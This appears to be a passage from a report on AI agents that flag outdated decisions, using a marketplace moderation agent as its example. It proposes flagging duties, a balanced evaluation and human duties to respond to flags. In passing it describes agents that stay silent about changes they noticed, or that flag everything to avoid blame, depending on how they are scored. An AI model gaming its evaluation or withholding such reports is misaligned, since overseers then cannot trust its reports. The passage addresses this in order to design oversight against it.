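An organisation can allow its agents to flag outdated decisions or require them to. Agents that are only allowed to will probably flag few, judging by how often models in STALE accepted a false premise. But a duty to flag every outdated decision would be impossible to enforce, because when an agent flags nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed a change or noticed it and didn't report it. A duty would also encourage the agent to flag everything, so that it could never be faulted for missing a change.

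It works better to give the agent a narrower duty to answer a direct question about a decision at specified moments, such as when it receives news that matches a watch condition or before it relies on an old decision to do something new. German benefit offices have a comparable duty to act once they learn of a relevant change. The marketplace agent might have to recheck the seller's suspension before it deletes the shop's customer ratings.

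The agent should be able to answer that the decision still holds, that it may be out of date, or that there isn't enough evidence to tell. Without the last option, it would have to guess whenever a record is incomplete. Sun and He's audit has a similar category, and their system asks the user when an important fact is uncertain.

Outside those moments, the agent should still be allowed to flag anything it comes across, because it may find problems during tasks that nobody would have thought to list. For example, while drafting letters to suspended sellers, it might find that one letter cites a rule the marketplace has abolished.

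The marketplace can test whether the agent meets its duty with 100 cases that have gone out of date and 100 that haven't. It has to score both groups, because the agent will do best by staying silent if developers penalise only false flags, and by flagging every case if they reward only correct ones. The test should include requests that rest on a false premise as well as direct questions, since an agent that answers the questions correctly may still miss the same change during ordinary work.

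If agents have a duty to flag out-of-date decisions, people need a duty to answer those flags. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no flag led to a response that removed the error. Each flag about a seller should therefore have a named moderator and a deadline, and go to the moderator's manager if the deadline passes. The moderator should record why they accepted or rejected the flag, so that the agent's next check starts from that reason instead of repeating the same doubt.
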